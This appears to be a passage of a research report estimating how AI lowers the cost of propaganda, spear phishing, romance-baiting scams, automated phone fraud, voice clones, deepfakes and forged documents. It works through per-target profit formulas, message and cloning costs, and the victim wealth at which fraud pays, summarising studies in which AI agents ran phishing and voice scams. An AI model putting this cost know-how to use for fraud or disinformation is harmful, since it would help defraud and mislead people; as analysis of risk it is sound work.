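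Detection software now recognizes AI-written text much better than people do. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, ran detectors on about 36,000 documents. Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the texts whose ideas and wording both came from AI. Of 9,687 human documents, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. A platform that checks for AI text can therefore catch unedited propaganda that its intended voters would take for human writing.

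### Rewording copied posts

In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an operator gains anything by having a model reword posts instead of pasting identical copies. They collected copied posts from two American campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 election was stolen and the other that an elite had planned the COVID-19 pandemic, and had GPT-3.5 paraphrase them. Paraphrasing made the vocabulary 44% more varied but kept the meaning close to the original. They then showed reworded posts, identical copies or unrelated posts to 1,200 Americans.

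Neither kind of repetition made participants as a whole significantly more likely to believe the claims. Compared with the unrelated posts, only the reworded posts raised participants' estimates of how widely other people accepted the story, but the difference between reworded and identical posts was not significant. Only the identical posts made people less willing to share a post, and the difference from reworded posts fell just short of significance. In an exploratory analysis, reworded posts raised belief in the exact claims more among Republicans than among Democrats.

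Agreement nearly doubled in Goldstein's experiment, by contrast, and the choice of claims may explain much of the difference. Few Americans had a settled view about medical supplies in Syria, but by 2024 nearly everyone had heard the stolen-election claim. Participants' average belief in the posts was about 2.5 on a six-point scale, and an editor could have polished the wording further without changing that. The designs also differed, and Dash and colleagues think theirs may have been poorly suited to detecting the effect of repetition.

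Rewording helped more clearly against detection software. Five older detectors recognised between 5% and 62% of the reworded posts about the election as AI text, and most barely beat chance at telling them from the human originals. That result is now dated. In the November 2026 tests by Desai and colleagues, the six leading closed models correctly labelled between 77% and 81% of texts in which AI had written or reworked a person's ideas. They were still less reliable on these texts than on fully AI-written ones, and the documents averaged 751 words, whereas a 30-word post gives a detector far less text to analyse.

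### Changing opinions

Changing how someone feels about immigration is a different task from getting them to accept a claim about Syria. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment from August 2025 in which Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 argued for immigration in text chats. On average, the chats moved participants' opinions by 0.203 points on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.135 for a video of a human advocate. The video lasted at most a minute, while a typical chat contained 614 words from the model, so the extra time may explain some of the difference.

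Nobody edited those chats, and an operator running thousands of them couldn't edit them all. This format meets the third standard without an editor. For ordinary written text, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes from several studies that AI can match human experts at convincing people. Tailoring messages to each reader may add little. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive and another in which personalisation had only small effects.

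These results may not show how much editing a propagandist would need to do. Participants in such experiments have agreed to take part and pay attention, and the models usually argue for a position rather than present an invented event as real. Readers can check an invented event, and one wrong name may be enough to expose it.

### How long the editing takes

None of these experiments measured how long people take to review political text. The closest evidence comes from *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), in which 81 people wrote personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies, partly alone and partly by editing an AI draft. Participants rated writing alone as only somewhat more time-consuming than editing. They reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts, and only three said they would prefer to use such drafts unedited in future. The edited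 texts were still closer in style to AI writing than to the participants' own, so ordinary editing doesn't remove the traces that detection software looks for.

Vows are an extreme case because the writer has to sound like one particular person. An operator impersonating a known politician has a similar problem, but one inventing an anonymous commenter does not. The speed-up therefore depends on whether the reviewer edits the text or only accepts or rejects it.

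Suppose a propagandist on Musser's midpoint wage of $5.47 an hour takes half an hour to write a 250-word article. The article costs $2.74 in wages. Reading an AI draft of the same length at 200 words a minute takes 75 seconds, which is 24 times faster. If the reviewer only rejects drafts that miss the point, and 89% pass as they did with GPT-3, each usable article costs about 13 cents in wages. If the reviewer instead edits every draft and saves only the 37% of writing time that Noy and Zhang measured among professionals, each article costs about $1.72, or 13 times as much. The experiments on belief give an operator little reason to pay for that editing when the claim is obscure and the readers are in a hurry.

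## How does automation change the cost and profit of targeted fraud?

Targeted fraud is the clearest case in which the cost of labour should affect how much deception takes place, because a fraudster can measure the return in money, while a propagandist can rarely put a price on a changed opinion. Somebody has to learn about the target, write to them and often keep up a conversation, and a fraudster will pay for that work only if the expected takings cover it.

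An attack on one target is worth making when

V × s × q > w × t + C

The left side is the expected takings. V is the payoff from a successful fraud, s is the share of targets who fall for the lie, and q is the conversion rate, meaning the share of deceived people who then lose money. The right side is the cost of one attack: the hourly wage (w) multiplied by the hours spent on each target (t), plus the price of computing and delivery (C). The total surplus from all targets has to cover any fixed cost, such as building a tool.

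Suppose one target in a hundred pays. A worker who earns $5 an hour and spends an hour on each target then costs $500 per paying victim, so people likely to lose less than $500 aren't worth approaching. If the work takes five minutes, the threshold drops to about $42. Lower labour costs per target raise the profit on rich victims, whom fraudsters would have attacked anyway, and make people with much less money worth attacking too.

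### A phishing trial with 101 people

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues measured s and t by experiment and took V and q from other sources. Spear phishing is sending a fraudulent email tailored to its recipient, usually to get them to open a link. The 101 participants, mostly students and researchers, had given their affiliation and field of work and expected to receive targeted marketing. Each got one of four kinds of email.

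| Kind of email | Share who clicked | Minutes charged per target | Profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% | 15 | −$4 |
| Written by human experts | 54% | 30 | −$2 |
| Written by AI, checked by a person | 56% | 4.4 | $37 |
| Written and sent by AI | 54% | 1 | $95 |

The profit is what remains after paying the worker $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage. The calculation assumes that a successful fraud brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to one. On the same assumptions, the smallest payoff that covers the cost of an attack falls from $216 with the experts' email to $11 with the automated one.

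The AI tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and used it to write an email. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. To see how much work this saved, Heiding and colleagues did the same job by hand for four targets, which took about 34 minutes per target, including 23 minutes of research. Checking and correcting the AI's work took 2 minutes 41 seconds on average, although the profit calculation uses 4 minutes 24 seconds. The fully automated emails cost about four cents each in model fees.

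These timings are a rare measurement of the review speed-up. Reviewing the text took 1 minute 36 seconds and writing it took 10 minutes 10 seconds, so review was 6.4 times as fast, close to Musser's midpoint of 6. Checking the research was about 22 times as fast as doing it. These ratios come from only four hand-made examples, but they suggest that AI saves a targeted fraudster more time on research than on writing.

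The reviewers changed the text of 48% of the emails they checked, and three-quarters of those changes were minor, such as replacing a word or two. Among recipients, 56% clicked in the checked emails and 54% in the unchecked ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. As with propaganda about obscure claims, there is little evidence that the editing was worth paying for.

Building the tool took about 260 hours, which Heiding and colleagues price at $62 an hour, for a total of $16,120. At the medium conversion rate, a fraudster would recover that cost after attacking 10,213 people. The number falls to 2,859 if 7.9% of clicks lead to a payment and rises to 54,123 if only 0.6% do. A fraudster who could buy the tool, or have a coding agent build most of it, would break even much sooner.

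### One email for 25 people

The human experts and the automated tool both achieved 54%, but each arm of the trial had only about 25 people, so the true rates could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction. Participants had also supplied their affiliation and field, which helped the tool find the right person.

The conversion rates are weaker still, because they come from legitimate marketing. The 7.9% rate is for food and drink, the 0.6% rate is for property, and 2.35% is the median across industries. Nobody knows whether fraud converts at similar rates, and the automated profit ranges from $18 to $339 an hour depending on which one is used. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that they also leave out the time needed to turn a click into money. If a worker spent five minutes on each person who clicked, the automated profit per target would fall from $1.58 to $1.33 at the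 2.35% rate, and from 30 cents to 5 cents at the 0.6% rate.

A more basic problem with the comparison to human writers is that the profit calculation counts half an hour of work for each recipient, although the experts wrote a single email for everyone in their arm, an invitation to apply for research posts in several disciplines. Spreading that half hour over 25 people leaves 72 seconds each and raises the experts' profit from about minus $2 an hour to about $80, compared with $95 for AI. The $80 is recalculated from Heiding and colleagues' inputs; they don't make this adjustment themselves. At the high conversion rate, the recalculation reduces AI's hourly profit from 55 times the experts' in the published table to 1.2 times.

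The shared and automated emails cost about the same per target, at 12 and 14 cents. The 14 cents includes a minute of human time, even though the automated process is supposed to need none. Without that minute, the automated email costs 5 cents, which is 7 cents less than the shared one. At that saving, a fraudster would have to attack about 230,000 people before the $16,120 tool became a better investment than the shared email.

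Heiding and colleagues argue that one email would not suit a larger and more varied audience, and they are probably right. An offer of research work appeals to students but not to plumbers. If the experts could reuse each email only five times, their profit would drop to about $12 an hour. AI therefore has the largest advantage when targets have little in common. A good template may work nearly as well against the staff of one company or the students of one university, and fraudsters could write templates long before language models existed.

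### What a message costs in 2026

The price of the text has since fallen further. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, had five models write 17,916 emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people, and sent none of them. They put the cost at 0.2 to 0.4 cents per email, but the token counts and prices they quote imply about 1.2 cents for GPT-4. Heiding's four cents also covered web searches, so the two studies' figures don't cover quite the same work.

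All five models were old by 2026. At the November 2026 price of GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's small model, the 208 tokens that GPT-4 wrote per email would cost about a hundredth of a cent. Failed attempts add little to the cost. In a smaller test of cost, Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues counted 60% of attempts as successful for Gemma 7B, the worst model, and 94% for GPT-4. Even Gemma's failures would raise a cost of 0.4 cents to only 0.7 cents. Paying a person the Russian wage to read each email for a minute would add 9 cents.

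In a test of quality, 70 people rated a mixture of fraudulent and genuine emails on a five-point scale of suspicion. The AI-written frauds scored 2.75, and real phishing emails from an industry database scored 4.44. The people who saw the AI-written frauds rated them as less suspicious than genuine office emails, which scored 3.11. But these readers did not know the people whose posts had supplied the details. A typical email contained only one or two facts about its target and many invented names and places, which the target would have been much better able to notice.

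Larger trials have sent AI-written emails to their intended recipients. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written emails that appeared to come from inside the organisation worked as well as emails by communications professionals. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) describes another, in which Czybik and colleagues used web searches to generate emails for around 7,700 recipients and recorded who clicked. The university study is much better evidence than Heiding's study of 101 people that AI can match a skilled writer. However, clicks don't measure the conversion rate, and the paper on coding agents points out that a click is often not enough to compromise a computer, because security systems check links and block automatic downloads.

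Delivery now costs more than the text. Spam filters block internet domains that send too many emails, so fraudsters have to keep buying new ones, which Heiding and colleagues estimate costs one cent per email. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues also conclude that the main difficulty has moved from writing messages to delivering them. If the text costs 0.4 cents and delivery costs one cent, then at Heiding's click and conversion rates, anybody with more than about $1.10 to lose would be worth attacking. That threshold is too low because it leaves out the cost of collecting the money. But making the text even cheaper would barely change who is worth attacking.

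### Weeks of conversation

Conversation takes far more labour than a single email. In romance-baiting, a fraudster poses as a friend or lover for weeks and then steers the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in this business in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors forced into it by criminal syndicates. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and won their trust, mostly by text and from scripts. The other 13% were managers and specialists, who took over to extract the money and ran the laundering and the technology.

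The workers choose targets by something close to the profit condition. Because winning trust takes so long, they drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. If conversation became nearly free, they would have less reason to drop anyone. But insiders said the syndicates leave the final stage to their most skilled staff, because one mistake can waste weeks of work. Automated conversation might therefore win the trust of more victims than those specialists could handle, and they would presumably still start with the richest.

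All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to polish and translate their messages and to draft replies, which they copied into the chat. In a few places, managers were testing whether one worker could use it to handle several victims at once. None of the insiders described an AI system that won a victim's trust entirely by itself. The main reason they gave was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than a commercial model.

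A rough calculation makes the insiders' explanation plausible for the time. A language model has to reread its instructions and the recent conversation before every reply. If it reads 3,000 tokens for each of 50 replies a day, a week of chat takes about a million tokens, or $3 at a price of $3 per million. *Tailored Truths* cites a cost of $2.13 an hour for trafficked workers in Myanmar. At that rate, a worker who spends 15 minutes a day on one victim costs $3.73 a week, or less if they chat with several people at once and give each message less attention. But a small model priced at 10 cents per million tokens would do the same reading for 10 cents, so the explanation may already be out of date.

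The worker's pay also excludes much of what forced labour costs a syndicate, which has to recruit, house and guard people and pay local authorities for protection. Police can destroy that investment by raiding the dormitory, which software doesn't need. Some other costs are the same whether a person or software talks to the victim. Insiders put the price of setting up a profile with someone else's identity papers at $70 to $100, and one said that a copy of a fake investment site cost a little over $200.

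Gressel and colleagues also compared an AI system with human conversation partners. Over a week, 22 volunteers texted two strangers, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One stranger was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both followed an agenda based on real scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. On the seventh day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. Volunteers also rated the AI higher on trust questionnaires, and most of them sent it well over half of their messages.

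The result rests on a difference of six people. The experiment compared AI with beginners, who lacked the months of practice that real scam workers have and were not coerced as those workers are. The requests also differed, since the humans recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with its own pretext. Because the volunteers had agreed to chat every day, the experiment couldn't measure how many people would ignore the first message or lose interest, as many of real scammers' targets do. It also gives little indication of how many people would hand over their savings, because it only asked them to install a free app.

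If AI does win more trust, that could matter more to a syndicate than saving on labour. Suppose one conversation in 500 ends with a victim losing $50,000, so the average conversation brings in $100. At $3.73 a week, twelve weeks of a worker's time cost about $45 per conversation, so free labour would raise the profit from $55 to $100. Doubling the share of conversations that succeed would raise it from $55 to $155, with labour costs unchanged. Victims of these scams often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, so success rates probably deserve more attention than the cost of a conversation.

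### Automated phone calls

Phone fraud used to need one human caller for each victim at a time. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built an automated caller from commercial speech and language services and used it to phone 240 people playing the role of a company secretary. Each person took three calls, and in one of them the automated caller tried to obtain a confidential detail, such as a password or the chief executive's direct number. Overall, 52% disclosed it, including 77% of those told only to behave professionally and 33% of those given the strongest warnings.

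A fraudulent call cost 39 cents on average. Dividing that by the success rates gives 50 cents per success against unwarned people and $1.16 against the most thoroughly warned. Heiding's assumptions of $136 and 2.35% would make each success worth about $3.20, so the calls would be profitable in both cases. But the participants were role-playing with an invented company's secrets, which they probably guarded less carefully than they would their own. The caller also used stock voices, so the experiment did not test the effect of cloning the voice of someone the target knows.

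Figueiredo and colleagues tested only automated calls, but their figures can be used to compare the cost with that of human callers. The average fraudulent call lasted 109 seconds. Excluding the phone line, the automated system cost 35 cents for that time, nearly all of it for the synthetic voice and the language model. A person on the average Russian wage would have cost 17 cents. But human callers are also paid while they dial, wait and leave messages. If they spent less than about half of their paid time talking to targets, the automated system would have been cheaper even in 2024.

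The automated caller didn't have to pass as human. When the researchers revealed that the callers were machines, 82% of participants said they had realised this at once or after a few exchanges. Some may have thought so only in hindsight, but many must have suspected a machine and given it the information anyway, perhaps because people are used to automated calls from legitimate companies.

Getting a password is only one part of committing fraud. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) tested whether an agent could talk to a victim while carrying out the fraud, for example by logging in to a bank and transferring money. They tried five scams five times each on real websites, and 36% of the attempts succeeded. A researcher played a gullible victim throughout, so the success rate measures how well the agent completed the steps, not how well it could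 persuade anyone.

The reported average cost per successful scam is under $0.75, but this excludes failed attempts. The bank transfer cost $2.51 when it worked, and it worked once in five attempts. If the failed attempts cost as much, each successful transfer cost about $12.50. The same adjustment raises the average across the five scams to roughly $3. Most of the bank transfer's cost came from feeding long web pages to the model, which would be much cheaper today. Many failures in the other scams came from misheard passwords and usernames, and newer speech models would presumably make fewer of these mistakes.

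### What the official loss figures record

If automation has made fraud much more profitable, losses should eventually rise. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, or IC3, takes reports from victims of online crime, mainly in the United States. IC3 (2026) counted 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 and losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than the year before. For the first time, it also counted complaints that mentioned AI. It received 22,364 of these, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of the total, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of that $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Losses to all investment fraud, with or without a mention of AI, were $8.6 billion.

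The FBI warns that the AI figure may be too low. A victim may notice that a celebrity video is fake but can't tell whether a language model wrote a convincing email. Romance scams have the same problem. If Gressel's interviews are representative, workers in the compounds used ChatGPT for many of their messages without their victims' knowledge, and IC3 puts 2025 losses from confidence and romance fraud at $929 million. The count may also be too high in places, since a complaint could mention AI only because the fraudster was selling a fake AI trading system.

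The figures also don't show how much of the fraud would have happened without AI. If a syndicate replaces a translator with a chatbot, the resulting losses count as "AI-related" even if it defrauds no more people than before. Even if AI caused the entire $893 million in losses, that would explain only about a fifth of the year's increase. A second year of figures will show whether the number of such complaints is growing, though part of any growth will come from victims who have learned to suspect AI.

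The profit condition also implies that if cheaper labour makes poorer victims worth attacking, the typical loss in AI-assisted fraud should be smaller than in other fraud. In the first year of data it was larger, at about $40,000 per complaint that mentioned AI, compared with $20,699 for all complaints. This may only reflect the large share of investment fraud, and people who lose $30 seldom report it to the FBI. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) gives a record $15.9 billion in reported scam losses, alongside estimates of more than $500 billion a year, so unreported losses could be large enough to hide a large rise in small frauds.

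## What do convincing fake voices, images, videos and documents cost?

The automated caller that Figueiredo and colleagues tested used stock voices, so it didn't have to imitate anyone the listener knew. Imitating a particular person used to take a good impersonator, or a patient editor with many recordings. In January 2024, Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, did it with commercial software in less than 20 minutes, by his own account.

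Two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a fake of President Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. In NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024), Carpenter, the magician who made the recording, said it cost $1 to make. Payment records show that he received $150 for it from the father of Steve Kramer, the political consultant who ordered it. Nobody else timed the work, but Carpenter's account is consistent with emails quoted in the *Forfeiture Order* (2024), in which the FCC, the US communications regulator, fined Kramer. Kramer emailed a script at 8:57 one morning and had two versions of the recording by 10:13.

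At the Russian wage of $5.47 an hour that Musser used, 20 minutes of work costs $1.82, so the recording cost less than $3 to make. Kramer told investigators that Carpenter seemed to know what he was doing and could do it fast, which is probably why Kramer paid about 50 times that much.

Every call used the same recording, so the recording was a fixed cost. CyberScoop's *Democratic operative behind Biden AI robocall says lawsuit won't 'get anywhere'* reports Kramer's claim that the robocall cost $500 to produce. If that sum covers everything, each of the 9,581 calls cost about 5 cents, including less than 2 cents for the recording. The FCC's $6 million fine comes to $626 a call.

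Kramer did most of the remaining work. He wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. He supplied a list of likely Democratic voters and told a calling company when to ring them. He also chose the number that would appear on their phones, which belonged to the household of a former state party chair who was running a pro-Biden campaign. Carpenter's software helped with none of this, and Kramer could do it quickly because he had spent decades in politics.

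The call convinced at least some people. By about eight that evening, the former party chair had received around a dozen calls from strangers, including a woman who said President Biden had phoned her. No one knows how many voters believed the message or stayed home. The FCC didn't need to establish this, because the law it applied requires an intent to deceive, whether or not anyone acts on the lie.

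### How often a cloned voice passes

A convincing voice clone has to sound like the right person and like a real human. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested both. They cloned the voices of 220 people with a service that cost as little as $5 a month, from the company whose software Carpenter had used. They then asked 304 listeners whether pairs of clips came from the same speaker. The median listener accepted a clone as the real speaker in 83% of pairs, compared with 100% when both clips were real recordings of the same person and 11% when they came from two people with similar voices. Another 300 listeners judged single clips and recognised 61% of the clones as AI.

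In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) ran a larger test with a newer cloning service and the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners matched a clone to the person it copied in only 59% of responses. But they also matched two real recordings of the same person only 69% of the time, probably because the recordings came from different interviews. The two experiments agree fairly well when clones are compared with real recordings. Listeners accepted a clone 86% as often as a real recording in *VIPBench* and 83% as often in the smaller test.

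Both results provide little evidence about people who know the speaker well. In 78% of Tang and Groh's judgements, the listener didn't correctly name the public figure. People match unfamiliar voices much less accurately than familiar ones, so a clone of a daughter's voice may be less likely to fool her mother than a clone of a senator's voice is to fool a stranger. A bad phone line and a frightening story would help the caller, but none of these experiments included them.

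An operator can also listen to the clones and throw away the bad ones. In Tang and Groh's data, a majority of listeners accepted the clone in 58% of pairs, which is a rough estimate of the share of voice clones that are usable. If each attempt had the same chance of success, an operator would need 1.7 attempts on average to get a clone that most listeners accept. At two minutes of listening per attempt and $5.47 an hour, the listening would cost about 31 cents in wages.

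How often people notice a fake voice depends heavily on the software that made it. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online listening game that covered 138 speech systems. Players recognised 71.2% of the fake clips, almost the same as the 72.9% in a 2021 version of the game. They did worse against newer systems, recognising 75.4% of clips from one older type of system but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which a fraudster is more likely to use.

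Players also became more suspicious of genuine speech. They recognised 72.7% of real clips as real in 2021 and 64.1% in 2026. This suspicion makes a fake voice somewhat less useful. But the players knew they were listening for fakes, and about half the clips were fake, so someone who answers the phone at work has less reason to suspect a fake than they did.

Other experiments suggest that people can hardly tell cloned voices from real ones. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners labelled 58% of clones and 62% of real voices as human, a difference that was not statistically significant. Listeners labelled only 41% of AI-generated voices that imitated nobody in particular as human. To make the clones, the researchers used about four minutes of recordings of each speaker, checked the results by ear and regenerated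 any with obvious faults. They then removed breaths and background noise from every clip, including the real ones, which may have made the real voices sound less human.

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, got a more dramatic result with scam scripts: their 22 participants were right only 37.5% of the time, and most of them took five of the eight human recordings for AI. But only two people had made those recordings, reading scripts with the "uhs" and pauses written in. The experiment may mainly show that people sound artificial when they read scripted hesitations aloud.

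The claim of below-chance detection in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026) needs similar care. Its 47 listeners were asked to mark the parts of a clip that sounded synthetic. For a fully synthetic clip, the score was the share of its length that the listener marked. A listener who rightly suspected the voice but marked only two odd moments would therefore have scored close to zero.

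Software detects fake voices better than people do. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time overall and about 84% of the time on the hardest type of system. If a bank's detector caught 84% of fake callers, a fraudster would get past it about once in six calls. At the 39 cents a call that Figueiredo and colleagues measured, each success would cost roughly $2.40, provided the bank let the same fraudster keep trying. A bank whose software checks only whether the voice matches the customer's may be easier to fool than one with a human clerk. Tang and Groh warn that such systems would probably accept clones that people hear as somebody else.

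### Still pictures

Studies appear to disagree about how well people can spot AI-generated images. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), participants saw one face at a time, either a photograph or an image made in July 2025 with ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which appears to cover the same test, reports that people correctly identified 84.7% of the AI portraits and 85.7% of the real photographs. But Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, reports an average accuracy of 54% among 165 people, barely better than guessing.

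Selection probably explains much of the gap. Pavão wanted difficult cases and carefully chose the AI images, which were made with the image generator Midjourney. Some of them fooled people far more consistently than others. The generators and participants also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of selection. Still, it suggests that a person with a good eye can take output that most people would recognize as fake and pick out a set that most people can't distinguish from photographs.

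Selecting images this way is cheap. If one image in ten is good enough and the operator looks at each for ten seconds, finding a usable one takes 100 seconds on average, or 15 cents at $5.47 an hour. Many operators would have no reason to be so selective, because Pavão's participants spent only 7.3 seconds on each image and people scrolling through a feed probably spend less.

Before generative AI, a forger who wanted a picture of an event that never happened had to stage it or edit a photograph. A cheap fake, such as a miscaptioned photograph, was easier to make and still is, and it has no strange hands or melted lettering for a viewer to notice. AI saves the most labour when no suitable picture exists, for example when the forger needs a particular politician in a particular room.

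### Video

Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real clips and 18 AI clips, made in three ways.

| Kind of clip | Share judged correctly |
|---|---|
| AI, from a written description | 43% |
| AI, extending the frame of existing footage | 49% |
| Real footage | 64% |
| AI, animating a still picture | 79% |

Viewers judged 57% of the clips made from written descriptions to be real, not far below the 64% for real footage. They identified most of the animated pictures as fake. Each method had only six clips, so a few unusually good or bad ones could have shifted the results substantially. The experiment also used three different video generators, so the ranking may reflect the software as much as the method.

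If the ranking holds, the cost of a convincing fake depends partly on its subject. A forger can create a flood in an unnamed town from a written description, but one who needs a recognisable mayor or street will often have to start from an existing picture. Viewers caught four in five of the clips made from pictures.

Researchers who need convincing AI videos still put a lot of work into selecting them. For *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), researchers generated clips with three leading tools, screened them for realism and tested 58 candidates, including matching real footage, on 100 people before choosing 42. An operator could skip the test audience, but someone would still have to watch the clips. The researchers also found that people who overestimated their ability to spot AI video were more inclined to share videos, so a clip need not fool careful viewers to spread.

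Sound gives viewers more to judge a speech by. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, tested people on real and invented speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Participants told real speeches from invented ones 57% of the time from a transcript, 64% from silent video, 81% from sound alone and 86% from video with sound. They knew how the two men talk, and a forger who adds a voice and a face has to get both right.

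A later experiment in the same series compared hired voice actors with synthetic speech from 2023 software. Viewers caught 83% of the fakes voiced by actors and 72% of those with synthetic voices. This is one of the few direct comparisons between AI and the method it replaces. The synthetic voices were more convincing and, since they needed no actor, presumably cheaper.

Visible faults make a video only slightly less credible. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) ran the main test for *Is Seeing Believing?* in September 2023. They showed 365 Americans a seven-minute lesson about viruses, either as filmed or with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. On a scale from 1 to 7, average credibility fell from 6.18 for the real video to 5.64 for the version with both. A synthetic face or voice alone made no statistically significant difference.

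More than half of those who saw the fully synthetic version suspected digital alteration, but they still found the lesson credible on average, perhaps partly because it was true. A lie about a politician might lose more credibility if viewers noticed a badly matched jaw. In another of the experiments, a ghostly double image over genuine footage lowered credibility from 6.2 to 5.8, so viewers may have been reacting partly to poor picture quality. Current video tools leave fewer such faults than those of 2023, and an operator can discard the worst clips, so removing the remaining faults is unlikely to justify much editing.

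Some fabrications do damage even when viewers recognize them as fake. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports an experiment in which manipulated clips reduced support for a politician among viewers who suspected the footage, and fact-checks did not fully repair the harm. A smear may therefore require less realism than a fraud meant to make a bank release money.

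### What a paid deepfake buys

The most useful evidence on spending comes from an Irish experiment. In *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) asked a first-year undergraduate to make political deepfakes quickly with easily available online tools. They then asked 443 people whether they remembered invented scandals about Irish politicians, presented as text, synthetic audio or video. Hedrih (2025) gives the results by format in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*.

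| How people met the invented story | Share who "remembered" it | False memories per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 6% | 60 |
| Amateur audio or video deepfake | 14% | 140 |
| Deepfake made with a paid service | 25% | 250 |

On these figures, paying for better quality adds 110 false memories per 1,000 viewers. If the service cost $50, each extra false memory would cost 45 cents with 1,000 viewers and $4.55 with 100. The operator could instead try to reach more people with plain text, but would need about 4,200 readers to match the 250 false memories the paid deepfake produces among 1,000 viewers. The deepfake is the better buy only if it costs less than reaching the additional 3,200 readers.

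The 25% figure is uncertain. It probably rests on little more than a hundred people, perhaps fewer, because the 443 people were spread over at least four formats. Hedrih mentions the paid version's effect on voting for only one of the two politicians, Simon Harris, so part of the difference may come from his story being easier to believe.

Better quality did not clearly change more votes. Hedrih reports that the paid deepfake reduced willingness to vote for Harris by 23% and the audio-only version by 31%. The deepfakes of the other politician, Mary Lou McDonald, had no effect on voting. Murphy and colleagues themselves put the largest fall at "up to 20%", and it is unclear why the figures differ. They conclude that deepfakes planted false memories but were not consistently more effective than simple text.

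Barari, Lucas and Munger reached a similar conclusion with much better resources in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. They made their videos with industry partners and a professional actor, and people found them about as credible as the same falsehoods in text or audio. An operator who only wants people to believe a false political story may therefore get most of the effect from a paragraph of text.

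The false memories were also fragile. When asked directly which stories were fake, more than three-quarters of Murphy and colleagues' participants identified the invented one, though a third also rejected a true one. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting change in beliefs or memories after the researchers had explained the deception, but people deceived by a real smear may never get that explanation.

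### Documents that somebody checks

Few people who answer a robocall try to verify it, but forged documents usually go to someone whose job includes checking them and who can examine more than their appearance.

| Document | What else may have to agree | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | The card payment and the shop's sales record | Bank and shop |
| Identity paper | The issuing office's entry and the holder's face | Government and holder |
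| Claims photograph | The original file, repair estimates and the damage itself | Claimant, repairer and building owner |
| Court exhibit | Testimony about its origin and other copies | Witnesses and the opposing side |
| Research data | Raw files, laboratory notes and a repeat of the experiment | Laboratory and other scientists |

The document's appearance is the part that AI makes cheap to fake, as with Ferrara's expense receipts. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), on synthetic evidence in court, cites a test of whether people could detect AI images of landscapes, buildings and interiors. They did so with moderate accuracy overall, but much less often when the images came from more advanced models. A photograph of a flooded kitchen is closer to those images than to the portraits that people judged well.

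The success rate of forged documents is much harder to measure than that of cloned voices. A company can count the false receipts it rejects, but not the ones it pays, because it records those as genuine. A rise in detected forgeries may mean that employees are submitting more of them, that checking has improved, or both. Expense fraud at least leaves some detected cases to count. For AI-made identity papers, court exhibits and research data, a reliable success rate would require a test in which the researchers knew which documents were false.

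The Biden case shows how outside records make a fabrication harder. Carpenter's story and a screenshot of a text message would both have been easy to fake. NBC News compared his account with call logs and payments, and used a records search to match the phone number in the messages to Kramer. Under subpoena, Kramer later produced emails that confirmed the script and the recordings. To fake all of this, Carpenter would have needed several other people to cooperate, or access to records he did not control.

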